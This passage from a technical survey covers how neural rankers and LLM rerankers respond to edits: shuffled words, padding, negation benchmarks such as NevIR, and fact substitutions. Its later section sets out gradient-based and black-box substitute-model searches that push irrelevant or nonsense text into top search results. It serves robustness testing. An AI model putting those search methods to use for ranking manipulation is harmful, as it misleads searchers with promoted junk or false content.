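| Shuffle all words | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Shuffle the prepositions | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.61 |
| Remove function words and punctuation | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.94 | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| Reduce words to dictionary form | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.59 |
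| Replace the passage with the query | +0.99 | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.98 | +0.67 |
| Append predicted questions | +0.33 | +0.41 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Append an off-topic sentence (relevant passages only) | −0.18 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.27 |

The results on style come from "dataset transfer" tests, which use pairs of texts from other datasets.

### Word order

Shuffling the words of a passage destroys its meaning, so the passage's score should fall. BM25 ignores word order, so its scores cannot change. The feature-based ranker's scores can, probably because its features include a small language model's estimate of how likely a sequence of words is.

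BERT and T5 respond more strongly to changes in word order when the passage is relevant. They scored −0.66 and −0.85 respectively on relevant passages, and −0.28 and −0.67 on the rest. A score of −0.66 means that at least 66% of the relevant passages fell by more than δ. Reporting this as fragility would be a mistake, because a ranker that ignored word order would be perfectly stable on this test but would also miss the swap of "dogs" and "humans" in the xylitol document.

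Most of the effect comes from word order within sentences. Shuffling the words inside each sentence lowered scores almost as much as shuffling the whole passage (−0.34 for BERT and −0.67 for T5), while rearranging intact sentences had a much smaller effect. T5's scores also changed when only the prepositions changed places. That sensitivity could be useful for a query about flights from Paris to Rome, where swapping "from" and "to" reverses the trip. But T5's scores changed just as much on non-relevant passages, so the cause may have been broken grammar rather than the change in meaning.

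*The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022) seems at first to contradict these results. When Rau and Kamps shuffled the words in both queries and passages for a BERT cross-encoder on the 2020 TREC queries, nDCG@10 fell from 0.690 to 0.518, still above BM25's 0.480. When they also trained the model on shuffled text, the score recovered to 0.667. A version without position vectors, trained for ranking in the same way, reached 0.663. They concluded that word order plays no critical role in BERT's success at ranking.

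With 54 queries, their test could easily have missed a real loss of that size, and the survey by Lin and colleagues reports a larger loss for monoBERT without position vectors. Still, the version without positions kept seven eighths of BERT's lead over BM25. The two studies measure different things. BERT trained on normal text responds to word order, but few benchmark queries depend on that response. A new ranker could therefore lose its sensitivity to word order in training with little change in nDCG, and a shuffling test would detect the loss.

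### Function words and word endings

Removing punctuation and function words (such as "the" and "of") had opposite effects on BERT and T5. EPIC fell even further than T5, although it uses the same BERT model as the cross-encoder, so the underlying language model alone doesn't explain the difference.

BERT's average of +0.18 for removing function words combines a rise for non-relevant passages (+0.34) with a fall for relevant ones (−0.26). Stripping function words from every candidate would therefore tend to narrow the gap between relevant and non-relevant passages. Older engines often stripped these words and reduced others to their stems, because neither step hurts keyword matching. T5's scores fell sharply under both treatments, so a neural ranker should receive the original text.

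The correct response to this edit depends on which words it removes. Many lists of function words include "not", and removing every word on such a list would turn the first sentence of the xylitol document into "Xylitol safe humans dogs". A tester who wants an edit that preserves the meaning has to keep the negations.

### Added text

Adding an off-topic sentence to the end of a relevant passage does not help the reader, so the passage's score should stay the same or fall. BM25's scores fell, but BERT's and T5's rose. The feature-based ranker's scores also rose, by slightly more than BERT's, so the fault is not limited to neural rankers.

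Length alone doesn't explain the effect. When two passages contained the same total number of query words, BM25 favoured the shorter one (−0.35), while BERT (−0.07) and T5 (+0.04) showed almost no preference.

More seriously, Tamber and Lin (2025) object in *Illusions of Relevance* that MacAvaney and colleagues took the added sentences from passages that a search had already retrieved for the query, so the sentences were still related to it. BM25's results support the objection. Its average on non-relevant passages was +0.06, and an added sentence can raise a BM25 score only if it contains a query word. Some of the increase for BERT and T5 may therefore be a response to query-related text.

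Tamber and Lin used random sentences instead. For each of 97 TREC queries they took the passage that a reranker scored highest, inserted a sentence from anywhere in MS MARCO, and ranked the padded copy against the other candidates, including the original. They repeated this with five sentences per query. The copy can come first only by outscoring the original:

| Reranker | First place, sentence at start | In the middle | At the end |
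|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| monoT5-base | 0.4% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| monoT5-large | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| RankT5-base | 7.2% | 4.9% | 14.2% |

They also count the attack as successful when the copy reaches the top five, which happened in up to 97% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean the ranker failed, because the copy still contains the best answer available and a correct ranker might well place it just below the original.

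Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, repeated the test on a reranker built from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from 2025. They padded each passage that had the top relevance grade at least 100 times, using different sentences, and the score rose in 21.1% of cases, including increases too small to affect a ranking. If the remaining scores all fell, the signed average (with no threshold) would be about −0.58, compared with +0.27 for T5 in 2020. Padding still raises some scores, but the finding that it raises them on average has not held up with unrelated sentences. The model, the sentences and their placement all changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference.

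An LLM is a poor judge for this test. GPT-4o gave the padded passage the top grade in 53% of cases when Tamber and Lin put the random sentence first, and in 31% when they put it last. The rerankers mostly showed the opposite pattern.

DocT5Query appends predicted questions to a document so that keyword retrieval can find it even if its author used different words from the searcher. The added questions raised BM25's scores, as intended, but lowered BERT's and T5's. MacAvaney and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that a string of questions after a paragraph looks unlike the ordinary passages in the training data. A search engine can avoid the problem by using the expanded text for first-stage retrieval and the original text for reranking.

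Replacing a whole passage with the query raised the score under almost every ranker. The effect under T5 was smaller for relevant passages (+0.27) than for non-relevant ones (+0.82), as it should be, since only the relevant passages contained an answer that the replacement removed. Inserting the query into an unrelated passage has a much weaker effect, which depends on where the query is placed. In Tamber and Lin's experiments, MiniLM ranked such a passage first in 13.0% of cases with the query at the start and in 2.3% with it at the end.

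Publication dates are another common addition. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven LLMs rank 100 passages per query, then rank them again with an invented date before each one. The dates followed the original ranking, one year apart, from 1926 for the first passage to 2025 for the last. Passages moved by 1.8 places on average with GPT-4o and by 5.3 with Llama 3 8B in its worse case, and the top ten became up to 4.8 years newer. But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages it contained would have made it newer, including changes caused by a listwise reranker's ordinary variation.

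Their second experiment is more convincing. They took pairs of passages with the same relevance grade, added a 1980 date to the one the model had chosen and a 2025 date to the other, and had the model choose again. Up to 25% of the choices flipped on average. Swapping the dates would show how many flips come from adding any date at all.

### Fluency, formality and length

The fluency test compares sentences from English tests with their corrected versions, using a noun phrase that occurs in both as the query. BERT scored +0.10 in favour of the corrected version, T5 +0.12 and EPIC +0.19. When the spelling was corrected in both versions, T5 scored +0.21, so misspelt words don't explain its response. These effects are far smaller than those of shuffling, but the corrections also change the text much less. Two versions that state the same things should get the same score, and a ranker that gives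 clumsy English a lower score puts people who write in a second language at a disadvantage.

Formality had no consistent effect. On entertainment questions from Yahoo Answers, T5 scored formal answers higher (+0.19) and BERT showed no significant difference. On questions about family and relationships, BERT scored informal answers higher (−0.13) and T5 showed no significant difference.

The summary tests used a news headline as the query and compared a summary with the full article. With the BBC's one-sentence summaries, BERT favoured the summary (+0.49) and T5 was nearly neutral (−0.03). With the Daily Mail's longer summaries, T5 strongly favoured the article (−0.68), BERT mildly favoured it (−0.15) and EPIC favoured the summary (+0.52). Neither shorter nor longer texts scored consistently higher across these three models.

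How LLM rerankers respond to document length depends on how the method extracts a ranking from the model. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) collected over 4,000 cases where the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. GPT-4, prompted to order the documents, ranked the short relevant document above the long irrelevant one in 67% of cases. A method that adds up attention weights inside Llama 3.1 8B did so in 31% of cases, or 59% with a calibration step. Using only selected parts of the attention mechanism gave 69% with calibration. nDCG@10 on these cases never exceeded about 0.30, which suggests that many were hard for reasons other than length.

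Longer inputs can also make the whole ranking worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025), listwise rerankers did worse when each document took up too much of the prompt, while pairwise rerankers based on Llama did as well or better. A test that lengthens a document should therefore record the length of the whole prompt.

### Where the answer stands in the document

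Moving an answer from the first paragraph to the last seldom changes a document's relevance. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tests the effect without editing anything. It groups existing questions by where the answer occurs in the passage, and adds questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote about the first, middle or last third of web texts of 500 to 1,024 words. The figures are nDCG@10:

| Model | Answer in first 100 characters | After 500 characters | First third of long text | Last third |
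|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| text-embedding-3-large (one vector per text) | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| ColBERTv2 (one vector per token) | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.643 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (reranker) | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

Each column contains different questions, so one group could be harder than another. BM25 is a useful control because it ignores position, and its steady scores suggest that late answers aren't much harder to find. The reranker's scores are just as steady, and so are those of the two other rerankers tested. A reranker processes the document together with the query, while the other two neural models encode the document without the query. The reranker result holds only for text within its input limit.

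*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) confirms the weakness of embedding models by moving the same evidence sentence away from the start of a document, which lowered the document's score under every retriever tested. Much of this sensitivity to position comes from training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on examples with the evidence in different places, and a balanced mixture cut the sensitivity by 56% to 87%. If an engine uses a position-sensitive model for first-stage retrieval, moving an answer down the page could exclude the document before a robust reranker processes it.

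In MacAvaney and colleagues' test, shuffling a passage's sentences slightly lowered BERT's and T5's scores. This doesn't contradict the newer results, because shuffling breaks up the passage's argument as well as moving the answer.

A document's position in a prompt with many candidates can also interfere with any of these tests. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), language models that scored 90 passages in one prompt could barely distinguish relevant from non-relevant passages near the end, while batches of 30 worked much better. An edit to the eightieth passage in such a prompt might fail to change its score simply because of the passage's position.

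### Paraphrase and formatting

ABNIRML has no paraphrase test, and there is little direct evidence on how current rerankers respond to paraphrased documents. In the closest large study, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) reworded queries instead. They found that synonyms caused problems for every family of embedding model they tried, while full paraphrases did so mainly on some datasets, especially those with short queries. These results probably overstate the risk for documents, because one synonym replaces half of a two-word query but only a sixtieth of a typical passage, and the rest of the passage still shows its topic.

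*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* rewords documents but measures an LLM judge's response rather than a ranker's. The judge gave slightly more low grades to machine-rewritten MS MARCO texts than to the originals.

The effect of a free paraphrase is hard to interpret partly because it changes several things at once. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the rewrites in a widely used benchmark are typically shorter than the originals, so an apparent response to wording may be a response to length. Paraphrasing can also improve a language model's accuracy, according to *perturber* (2026), a software service for generating meaning-preserving edits. Likewise, a rewritten passage may deserve a higher ranking score because it is clearer. The service offers separate edits for vocabulary, grammar and register (formal, casual, academic,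 legal or suitable for a child). A tester can apply one at a time and discard rewrites whose length changes noticeably.

Similarly, *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tests formatting on models that write answers from retrieved documents, not on rankers. It presents the same title and text as JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown. The same templates would work for a reranker, although they add different numbers of tokens. Many engines also strip markup before scoring, so the tester should first check whether any of it reaches the model.

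### Results from 2020 that still need repeating

Rau and Kamps confirmed the response to shuffled words on another BERT model, but their work predates LLM rerankers. Researchers also don't seem to have rerun the tests of function words, word endings, prepositions, appended questions, fluency or formality on rerankers from 2025 or 2026. MacAvaney and colleagues released ABNIRML's code so that others could apply it to new models. BERT and T5 gave different results on several of these tests even though both were trained on MS MARCO, so results from either may not hold for a newer reranker.

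## Testing small edits that reverse or alter the meaning

A ranker whose score hardly changes when an author rewords a sentence may respond too little to small edits of any kind, including the addition of "not". This is hard to test because an unchanged score can be correct. For the query "xylitol dogs", a warning and its negation are equally on topic. A fair test of negation needs a query that only one of the two versions answers.

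### Two passages and two queries

In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) built 2,556 pairs of passages for such a test. They started from a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had edited real paragraphs to undo a negation or change what it covers. Paid workers then wrote one query for each passage. The workers could not write yes-or-no questions, since both passages would answer those, or use any word that occurs in only one passage of the pair, since keyword matching could then solve the task.

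One pair is about nickel coins. Passage 1 says that stainless steel replaced nickel in the late 20th century except in the United States and Canada. In passage 2 the replacement happened throughout both countries and elsewhere in the Americas. Suppose a ranker gives these scores for the two queries, shortened here:

| Query | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries did not replace nickel? | 4.1 | 3.8 |
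| Which countries replaced nickel? | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The ranker puts Passage 1 first for both queries, which is right for the "did not replace" query and wrong for the other. NevIR gives credit only if the ranker orders the passages correctly for both queries, so this pair counts as a failure. Random ordering would succeed on ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. A ranker that always puts the same passage first for both queries gets 0%, so a score well below 25% usually means that the ranker ignores the negation, not that it reverses its meaning.

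The scores also contain something that paired accuracy discards. Passage 1 leads by 0.3 under one query and by 0.2 under the other, so most of its lead is a fixed preference that has nothing to do with the question. Subtracting one lead from the other isolates the response to the negation:

$$I=[s(q_1,d_1)-s(q_1,d_2)]-[s(q_2,d_1)-s(q_2,d_2)].$$

Here *I* is 0.1. A ranker that ignores the negation has an *I* near zero. A ranker that responds to it, but too weakly to overcome a fixed preference, has a positive *I* and may still fail the pair. Reports should give *I* next to the accuracy and compare it with the threshold δ, because NevIR counts an order as correct even when the margin is far too small to matter in a real list.

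### Results by architecture

Besides cross-encoders, Weller and colleagues tested two main kinds of neural model that encode the query and the document separately. A bi-encoder turns each into one vector and compares the two, while a late-interaction model such as ColBERT keeps a vector for every token. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated nearly all of these tests with almost identical results and added newer models, including LLM rerankers that put the two passages in order.

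| Architecture | Paired accuracy, models from 2023 | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 7–11% | 7–23%, and 39% for GritLM-7B |
| Late interaction | 13–20% | none |
| Cross-encoder | 22–51% | 32–65% |
| Listwise LLM | none | 11–77% |

The test set has 1,383 pairs, which keeps sampling error under three percentage points, so the gaps between architectures are too large to be sampling error. They are also much larger than the gaps on ordinary benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter monoT5 ranks TREC passages about as well as any model in Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, but it scores 50.6% on this test set.

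Within a model family, larger models score higher. MonoT5's score rises from 27.7% to 50.6% as the model grows from 61 million to 2.85 billion parameters. But size doesn't predict scores well across families. RankLlama, with 7 billion parameters, scores 31.6%, while a Jina reranker with 278 million scores 65.2%.

Among the LLM rerankers, GPT-4o reached 70.1% and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, reached 77.3%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o to 76.9% but lowered Mistral-7B from 46.3% to 39.0%, so a tester can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

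### How well people do

NevIR's human baseline of 100% comes from only three people judging ten pairs each. Even if all thirty pairs were different, people with a true error rate of nearly 10% would get a perfect score one time in twenty.

Later checks suggest that the ceiling is lower. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 76 NevIR queries reviewed by hand in *Preference Is Not Position*. The review found a tie between the passages for 19 queries and could not settle four more. Of the 52 clear preferences that they could compare with the official label, 47 matched it. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) measured human paired accuracy at about 66% on their own test pairs. A language model wrote those pairs, though, so bad items probably explain some of the shortfall. I would treat o3-mini's remaining 23% as a mixture of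 model errors and doubtful labels until people have judged a few hundred NevIR pairs.

Petcu and colleagues also sorted NevIR's 225 validation pairs by type of negation. They found 79 with a plain "not" or "no", 54 with a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", 44 with a word that is negative in itself, such as "refuse" or "lack", and 31 with no negation at all. Models did better on plain negation than on the other two types, so a script that only inserts "not" tests the easiest of the three.

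### The right order in a full list

In NevIR, a ranker orders only two passages for each query. A final scorer has to order them among many others, and Bian and colleagues tested that directly. For each NevIR query, they pooled the results of three retrievers and ordered the pool in several ways. The baseline used a weighted sum of the retrievers' scores. A feature-based ranker, trained only on NevIR pairs, reordered the whole pool. Two neural rerankers, the BGE cross-encoder and the language model Qwen3-14B, reordered the baseline's top 20.

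| Ranker | Correct order, per query | Correct for both queries | Mean reciprocal rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted retrieval scores | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.58 |
| Feature-based ranker | 56.6% | 21.2% | 0.31 |
| BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 0.75 |

The baseline shows why a per-query figure is misleading. It ranks the passages correctly for 52.3% of queries but gets both queries right in only 10.8% of pairs, so in about 83% of pairs it ranks the same passage higher for both queries.

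The feature-based ranker doubled the baseline's paired accuracy but was much worse as a search engine. The correct passage fell from an average position of 4 to 92, and the wrong one ranked lower still, at 107. Under NevIR's own measure, this would count as an improvement. Any negation test on a final scorer should therefore report the correct passage's position as well as whether it ranks above the passage it is paired with.

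Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, and its prompt reserved grade 1 for passages that contradict or misattribute a condition in the query. When Qwen gave the two passages different grades, it seldom got the negation backwards, ordering them correctly 92% of the time. But for 27% of queries it gave both the same grade, usually a 4, and the passages kept the baseline's order, which was right about half the time. These ties account for 61% of the remaining failures, and a test that reports only the final order would not show them.

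### Queries that exclude something

The negation can also be in the query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,452 such queries in *ExcluIR*, such as one for science-fiction films of 2019 "besides" *Avengers: Endgame*. Each query comes with one document that fits and one that it excludes, so random ranking would put the right document higher 50% of the time. Keyword matching is badly suited to this task because naming the unwanted film raises the score of the page about it. BM25, a keyword-matching method, ranked the right document higher in 53.5% of cases. The best of the other retrievers in the main comparison did so in 68.3%.

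Van den Elsen and colleagues found that only cross-encoders and listwise LLMs did reasonably well on both ExcluIR and NevIR. They also trained four models on one dataset and tested them on the other, and only the monoT5 cross-encoder improved. For the other three, handling "not" in a passage and "besides" in a query seem to be separate skills, so passing one test is little evidence that a model would pass the other.

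With only two documents, a ranker can get the order right by favouring the one that satisfies the query's condition or by penalising the one that violates it. *CoDeR* (2026) adds a third document that is on topic but neither satisfies nor violates the condition. If the violating document still ranks above this neutral one, the ranker is rewarding the mention of the excluded thing.

### A contradiction benchmark where BM25 looks best

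In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 63,000 pairs of documents by having a language model find the sentence that supports a claim and rewrite it to support the opposite. In one document, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, and in the edited version it often remains elevated. They then ran three retrievers on the original search topics.

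For the smallest edits, which change less than 2% of a document's characters, BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, ranked the original above the edited version in 83% of pairs. Two dense retrievers (bi-encoders), Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Jina model, did so in about 50%.

That can't be the explanation, because BM25 has no way to represent a contradiction. An inserted "not" lowers the score only by making the document longer, as any other word would. A rewritten sentence may also lose a query word. The median BM25 gap on the smallest edits was 0.13, about what these effects would produce (one extra word lowered the xylitol document's score by 0.17). A control edit of equal length that kept the meaning would show how much of the 83% these effects explain.

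It also isn't clear that a retriever should rank the original first. The queries are topics and don't ask for one side of a claim, so a retriever that scores both versions alike could be behaving well. Still, the dense retrievers' near-even split shows that they barely separate a document from its contradiction, which fits their NevIR results. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, while the other judged so in only 58%.

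All three systems are first-stage retrievers, so these results do not describe rerankers, which do the final scoring. Bian and colleagues' test is the closest equivalent for rerankers. A tester could build a larger test from the contradiction pairs by turning each claim and its opposite into two queries, which would give every pair a correct order.

### Names, numbers, dates and qualifiers

Swapping a name or a number is easy to script. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid and "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles". It also documents two problems. Many passages contain no suitable name or number to swap, so the researchers had to log which edits were actually made. An earlier version of their code also calculated the number of passages to corrupt with a formula that never returned zero, so the control condition, which was meant to have no corrupted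 passages, had one.

Skipping unsuitable passages also narrows what a test covers. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of swapped names, discarded 43.3% of its source questions, mostly because the answer was not a named entity. The remaining questions test names but not descriptions or yes-or-no facts.

The most direct evidence on rerankers comes from Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took passages that answer a question, replaced the answer with another name or value of the same type, and put both versions into one document collection. For 200 affected questions, they counted how often a piece of text with the false answer reached the top five results, which a language model would then use to write a reply. This happened for 85.0% of the questions with plain vector retrieval, 69.5% after a BGE cross-encoder reranked the results, and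 92.0% after GPT-4o-mini reranked them.

The cross-encoder seems the least likely of the three to promote the false version, but it also ranked the correct answer highly least often. Across the experiment's questions, text containing the answer reached the top five 76.8% of the time with the cross-encoder, compared with 89.0% with vector retrieval and 96.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The rerankers that promoted the false version also promoted the true one, as one would expect if they were ranking by topic and ignoring the swapped name. A substitution test has to track both versions, or a ranker can score well because it ranks relevant text poorly.

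Zahweh and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare pieces of text and flag contradictions, and it caught 78.7% of them. Most of the contradictions it missed were in pairs that differed only in one name or number, a difference the model identified but classified as immaterial. An LLM may therefore be unreliable for checking such edits.

Qualifiers are harder to script because both answers can be true. Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026), in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, give the example of a role in *Wicked* that Kristin Chenoweth played on Broadway and Ariana Grande played in the film. The correct answer to a question about the Broadway production is Chenoweth, no matter how many pages mention Grande. In a side experiment, they used two cross-encoders to score passages and chose the answer with the highest-scoring passage. When a wrong answer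 appeared in more of the retrieved pages than the right one, MiniLM chose correctly 27% to 42% of the time and BGE-large 42% to 52%. MiniLM did worst on questions where the answer depends on the date.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because picking the most-mentioned answer would fail on every one of those cases by construction, and the rerankers had not been trained to choose answers. On the full sets, where the most-mentioned answer was not always wrong, both got between 55% and 60%. Still, these results would be hard to explain if the rerankers' scores depended much on the qualifier.

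Few tests so far change one number or date and measure a reranker's score directly, but NevIR's design is easy to adapt for this. For example, a reranker could score the xylitol warning dated 2026 and a copy dated 2006 for the queries "xylitol guidance 2026" and "xylitol guidance 2006". The correct order of the two documents reverses between the queries, and judging it requires no knowledge of toxicology. A general preference for recent dates cancels out of *I*.

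### Why rankers miss these edits

The most likely cause is training. The non-relevant passages in MS MARCO training usually differ from the relevant one in many ways, so matching the topic is nearly always enough to tell them apart. Weller and colleagues add that standard training sets have little negation in their queries, so a model that ignored "not" would perform almost as well on them.

What happens inside the models fits this account. ColBERT scores a document by finding, for each query token, the most similar document token, and adding up the similarities:

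$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\;u_i\cdot v_j.$$

In every example that Weller and colleagues inspected, no query token in the first version of ColBERT picked the negation word as its best match, so that word's own vector added nothing to the document's score. Bi-encoders gave the two passages almost identical vectors. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traced the calculation in a cross-encoder and found that it was close to BM25 with soft matching. Some attention heads add up approximate matches for each query word, adjusting for repetition and length, and others weight the totals by how rare the words are. Such a calculation would give "toxic" almost as much credit in "not toxic" as anywhere else.

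The best evidence that the data is at fault, and not only the architecture, is that further training on NevIR's own pairs lifted monoT5-base from 34.9% to about 71%. The network could represent the distinction all along. (Such training can damage ordinary ranking, so it is not a free repair.)

But training data can't fully explain these results. Bi-encoders and cross-encoders trained on the same MS MARCO questions differ by tens of points, and monoT5 improves when only its size increases. Processing the query and passage together evidently helps a model detect distinctions that its training hardly rewards.

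### Should a ranker detect falsehood?

Researchers disagree about how a good ranker should treat a passage that gives the wrong toxic dose when the query asks for the dose. This question arises in tests that substitute facts, because a reader can't order the passages without knowing which is true. It doesn't arise in NevIR, where a reader doesn't need that knowledge to order the passages.

One view is that ranking concerns what a document is about and whether it addresses the query, and that checking its truth is a separate task. TREC's standard judgments work this way. Zahweh and colleagues leave contradictions to a person, who decides which version enters the collection. Abrishamchian and colleagues go further, arguing that a retriever should find what the collection supports, not what is likely in general. They worry that a model will favour the familiar version of a claim. For example,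 a company that changed its refund policy last week would not want a ranker to place the new page low in the results because it conflicts with the training data.

The opposing view focuses on the harm that false passages can cause. *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) found that retrievers and rerankers were less accurate than the language models they were built from on the same factual questions. Training for similarity had removed some of their original knowledge. The paper calls for training that preserves factual accuracy, because a near-identical false passage can otherwise reach a system that repeats it confidently. Some official judgments support this position. As *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, TREC's Health Misinformation tracks give harmful documents negative grades, so ranking one highly is worse than ranking an irrelevant page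 highly.

Weller and colleagues open with a Google result that presented a list of things *not* to do after a seizure as things to do. The source page was correct and deserved its high position, but Google introduced the error by extracting the list without its heading. The case is therefore weaker evidence for truth-sensitive ranking than it seems.

The two views lead to different expected responses:

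| Query and edit | If relevance alone counts | If truth also counts |
|---|---|---|
| The query states a condition, and the edit makes the passage violate it | Lower | Lower |
| The query is open, and the edit makes the answer false | Keep | Lower |
| The query is open, and two credible sources disagree | Keep both high | Lower one only if the evidence against it is good |

For a general-purpose neural ranker, the relevance-only column seems easier to defend as the default. The ranker receives only a query and a text, which often don't contain enough information to check a fact. A search engine has other signals for that, such as Google's page quality or Baidu's separate authority module, so it makes more sense to require accuracy from the final scorer than from the neural score. Medical search is an exception, where testers should use labels that record harm.

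A test shouldn't rely only on expecting a ranker to keep its score after an edit, because a ranker that can't detect the edit passes automatically. Testers can avoid this by scoring both versions of the passage under an open query and under a pair of queries that distinguish them. Suppose a ranker keeps its score for "how much xylitol is toxic to dogs" but correctly reorders the passages for "xylitol toxic above 0.1 g per kg" and "xylitol toxic above 10 g per kg". That ranker responds to the number when the query depends on it. If it fails to reorder them, its steady score on the open query shouldn't count as a pass.

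## Searching for the edits that move a document most

A publisher who wants a higher position can keep trying different wordings until one works. An adversarial edit is found by this kind of search and is the change, among those the rules allow, that moves a document most. If a ranker responds correctly to 98% of synonym swaps, the search looks for the other 2%. The result therefore shows how far a determined author could move a document, not how often an ordinary rewrite causes an error.

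A successful search proves that a damaging edit exists. A failed search proves less, because a more thorough one might have found something.

### How a search works

The tester picks a query and a target document, usually one low in the list, because the first result can't rise. Next come the limits on the edit. A typical formulation asks for an edited document *d*′ that satisfies

$$\text{rank}(q,d')<\text{rank}(q,d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{sim}(d,d')\ge\varepsilon,$$

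where sim is the similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, a measure that often fails to detect a negation. Studies also limit how many words the search may change, which synonyms it may use, or where it may insert new text.

Trying every permitted edit is impossible. A 58-word passage with ten synonyms for each word has about 10<sup>60</sup> versions. The search therefore starts by finding the words with the most influence on the ranking. With white-box access, the tester can define a loss that shrinks as the target overtakes its competitors *c*:

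$$L=\sum_{c}\max\left(0,\;\beta-s(q,d)+s(q,c)\right).$$

Suppose the margin β is 1, the target scores 2.0, and three competitors score 3.5, 2.4 and 0.5. The first two competitors add 2.5 and 1.4 to the loss, and the third adds nothing because the target already outscores it by more than the margin. The total loss is therefore 3.9.

The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's vector shows how sensitive the loss is to that token, so the search concentrates on tokens with large gradients. A gradient of the score also gives a quick estimate of what a replacement would do. If the current token has vector *x* and the new one has vector *v*, the score should change by roughly

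$$(v-x)\cdot\nabla_x s.$$

The search uses a linear approximation of the ranker only to choose promising replacements, because the ranker is highly nonlinear. It then scores those replacements with the real ranker, keeps the best and repeats.

With black-box access, the tester has no gradients and may see only the order of a search engine's results. The tester can instead send the target ranker many queries, record its rankings, and train a substitute model to imitate them. The tester then uses the substitute's gradients to find candidate edits and checks those edits on the target.

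The number of edits a search tries strongly affects its result. Tamber and colleagues allowed each search for word or character changes up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 131,000 candidates for one passage. They found that smaller budgets could make models look misleadingly robust. They counted these searches as successful only when an irrelevant passage ranked first. Many other studies count any gain in rank, which can give the same ranker a much higher failure rate.

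### Nonsense that ranks in the top ten

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for text unrelated to a query that a ranking model still scored as highly relevant. They targeted Birch, which combines a document's BM25 score with BERT's scores for its sentences. For each of 50 topics, they took irrelevant newspaper articles that Birch had ranked between 900 and 1,000 and inserted text they had generated with full access to BERT.

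The search was not allowed to use the topic's content words or the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the topic. The inserted text therefore couldn't raise the BM25 part of the score. Even so, 49.9% of the articles reached the top ten and 86.7% reached the top 100. On average, BERT gave the inserted nonsense a higher score (1.62) than the best genuine sentence for the topic (1.34).

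When the search also had to produce natural-looking text, 12.3% of the articles reached the top ten. A simpler gradient search got none of them into the top ten, so a tester who tried only that method might have concluded that Birch was safe.

This is still some of the clearest evidence of a real fault, because neither keyword matching nor an improvement in the article can explain the rise. The evidence for the natural-looking text is slightly weaker because Song and colleagues used an automatic similarity measure, not human readers, to confirm that the text was unrelated to the topic.

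### Are older rankers safer?

In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), Wu and colleagues compared how rankers respond to edits made by people instead of a search algorithm. The edits came from students who had competed over eight rounds to raise their own documents in the rankings for 31 queries. Wu and colleagues measured how often each ranker's top result changed and how many pairs of documents switched order.

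BM25 and query likelihood, the two word-counting formulas, were the most stable. RankSVM, a feature-based ranker that adds up weighted features, was more stable than BERT, but LambdaMART, a more complex feature-based ranker, was the least stable of all. The results support the view that word counting is more stable, but not that feature-based rankers as a group are more stable than neural ones.

Not every change of order was a mistake. Assessors judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant, and some revisions may have improved a good page. How the rankers compared also depended on the test. When Wu and colleagues added one random typo to each query, MRR@100 fell by 28% for BERT and 23% for BM25 but only 13% for LambdaMART.

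### Replacing words with synonyms

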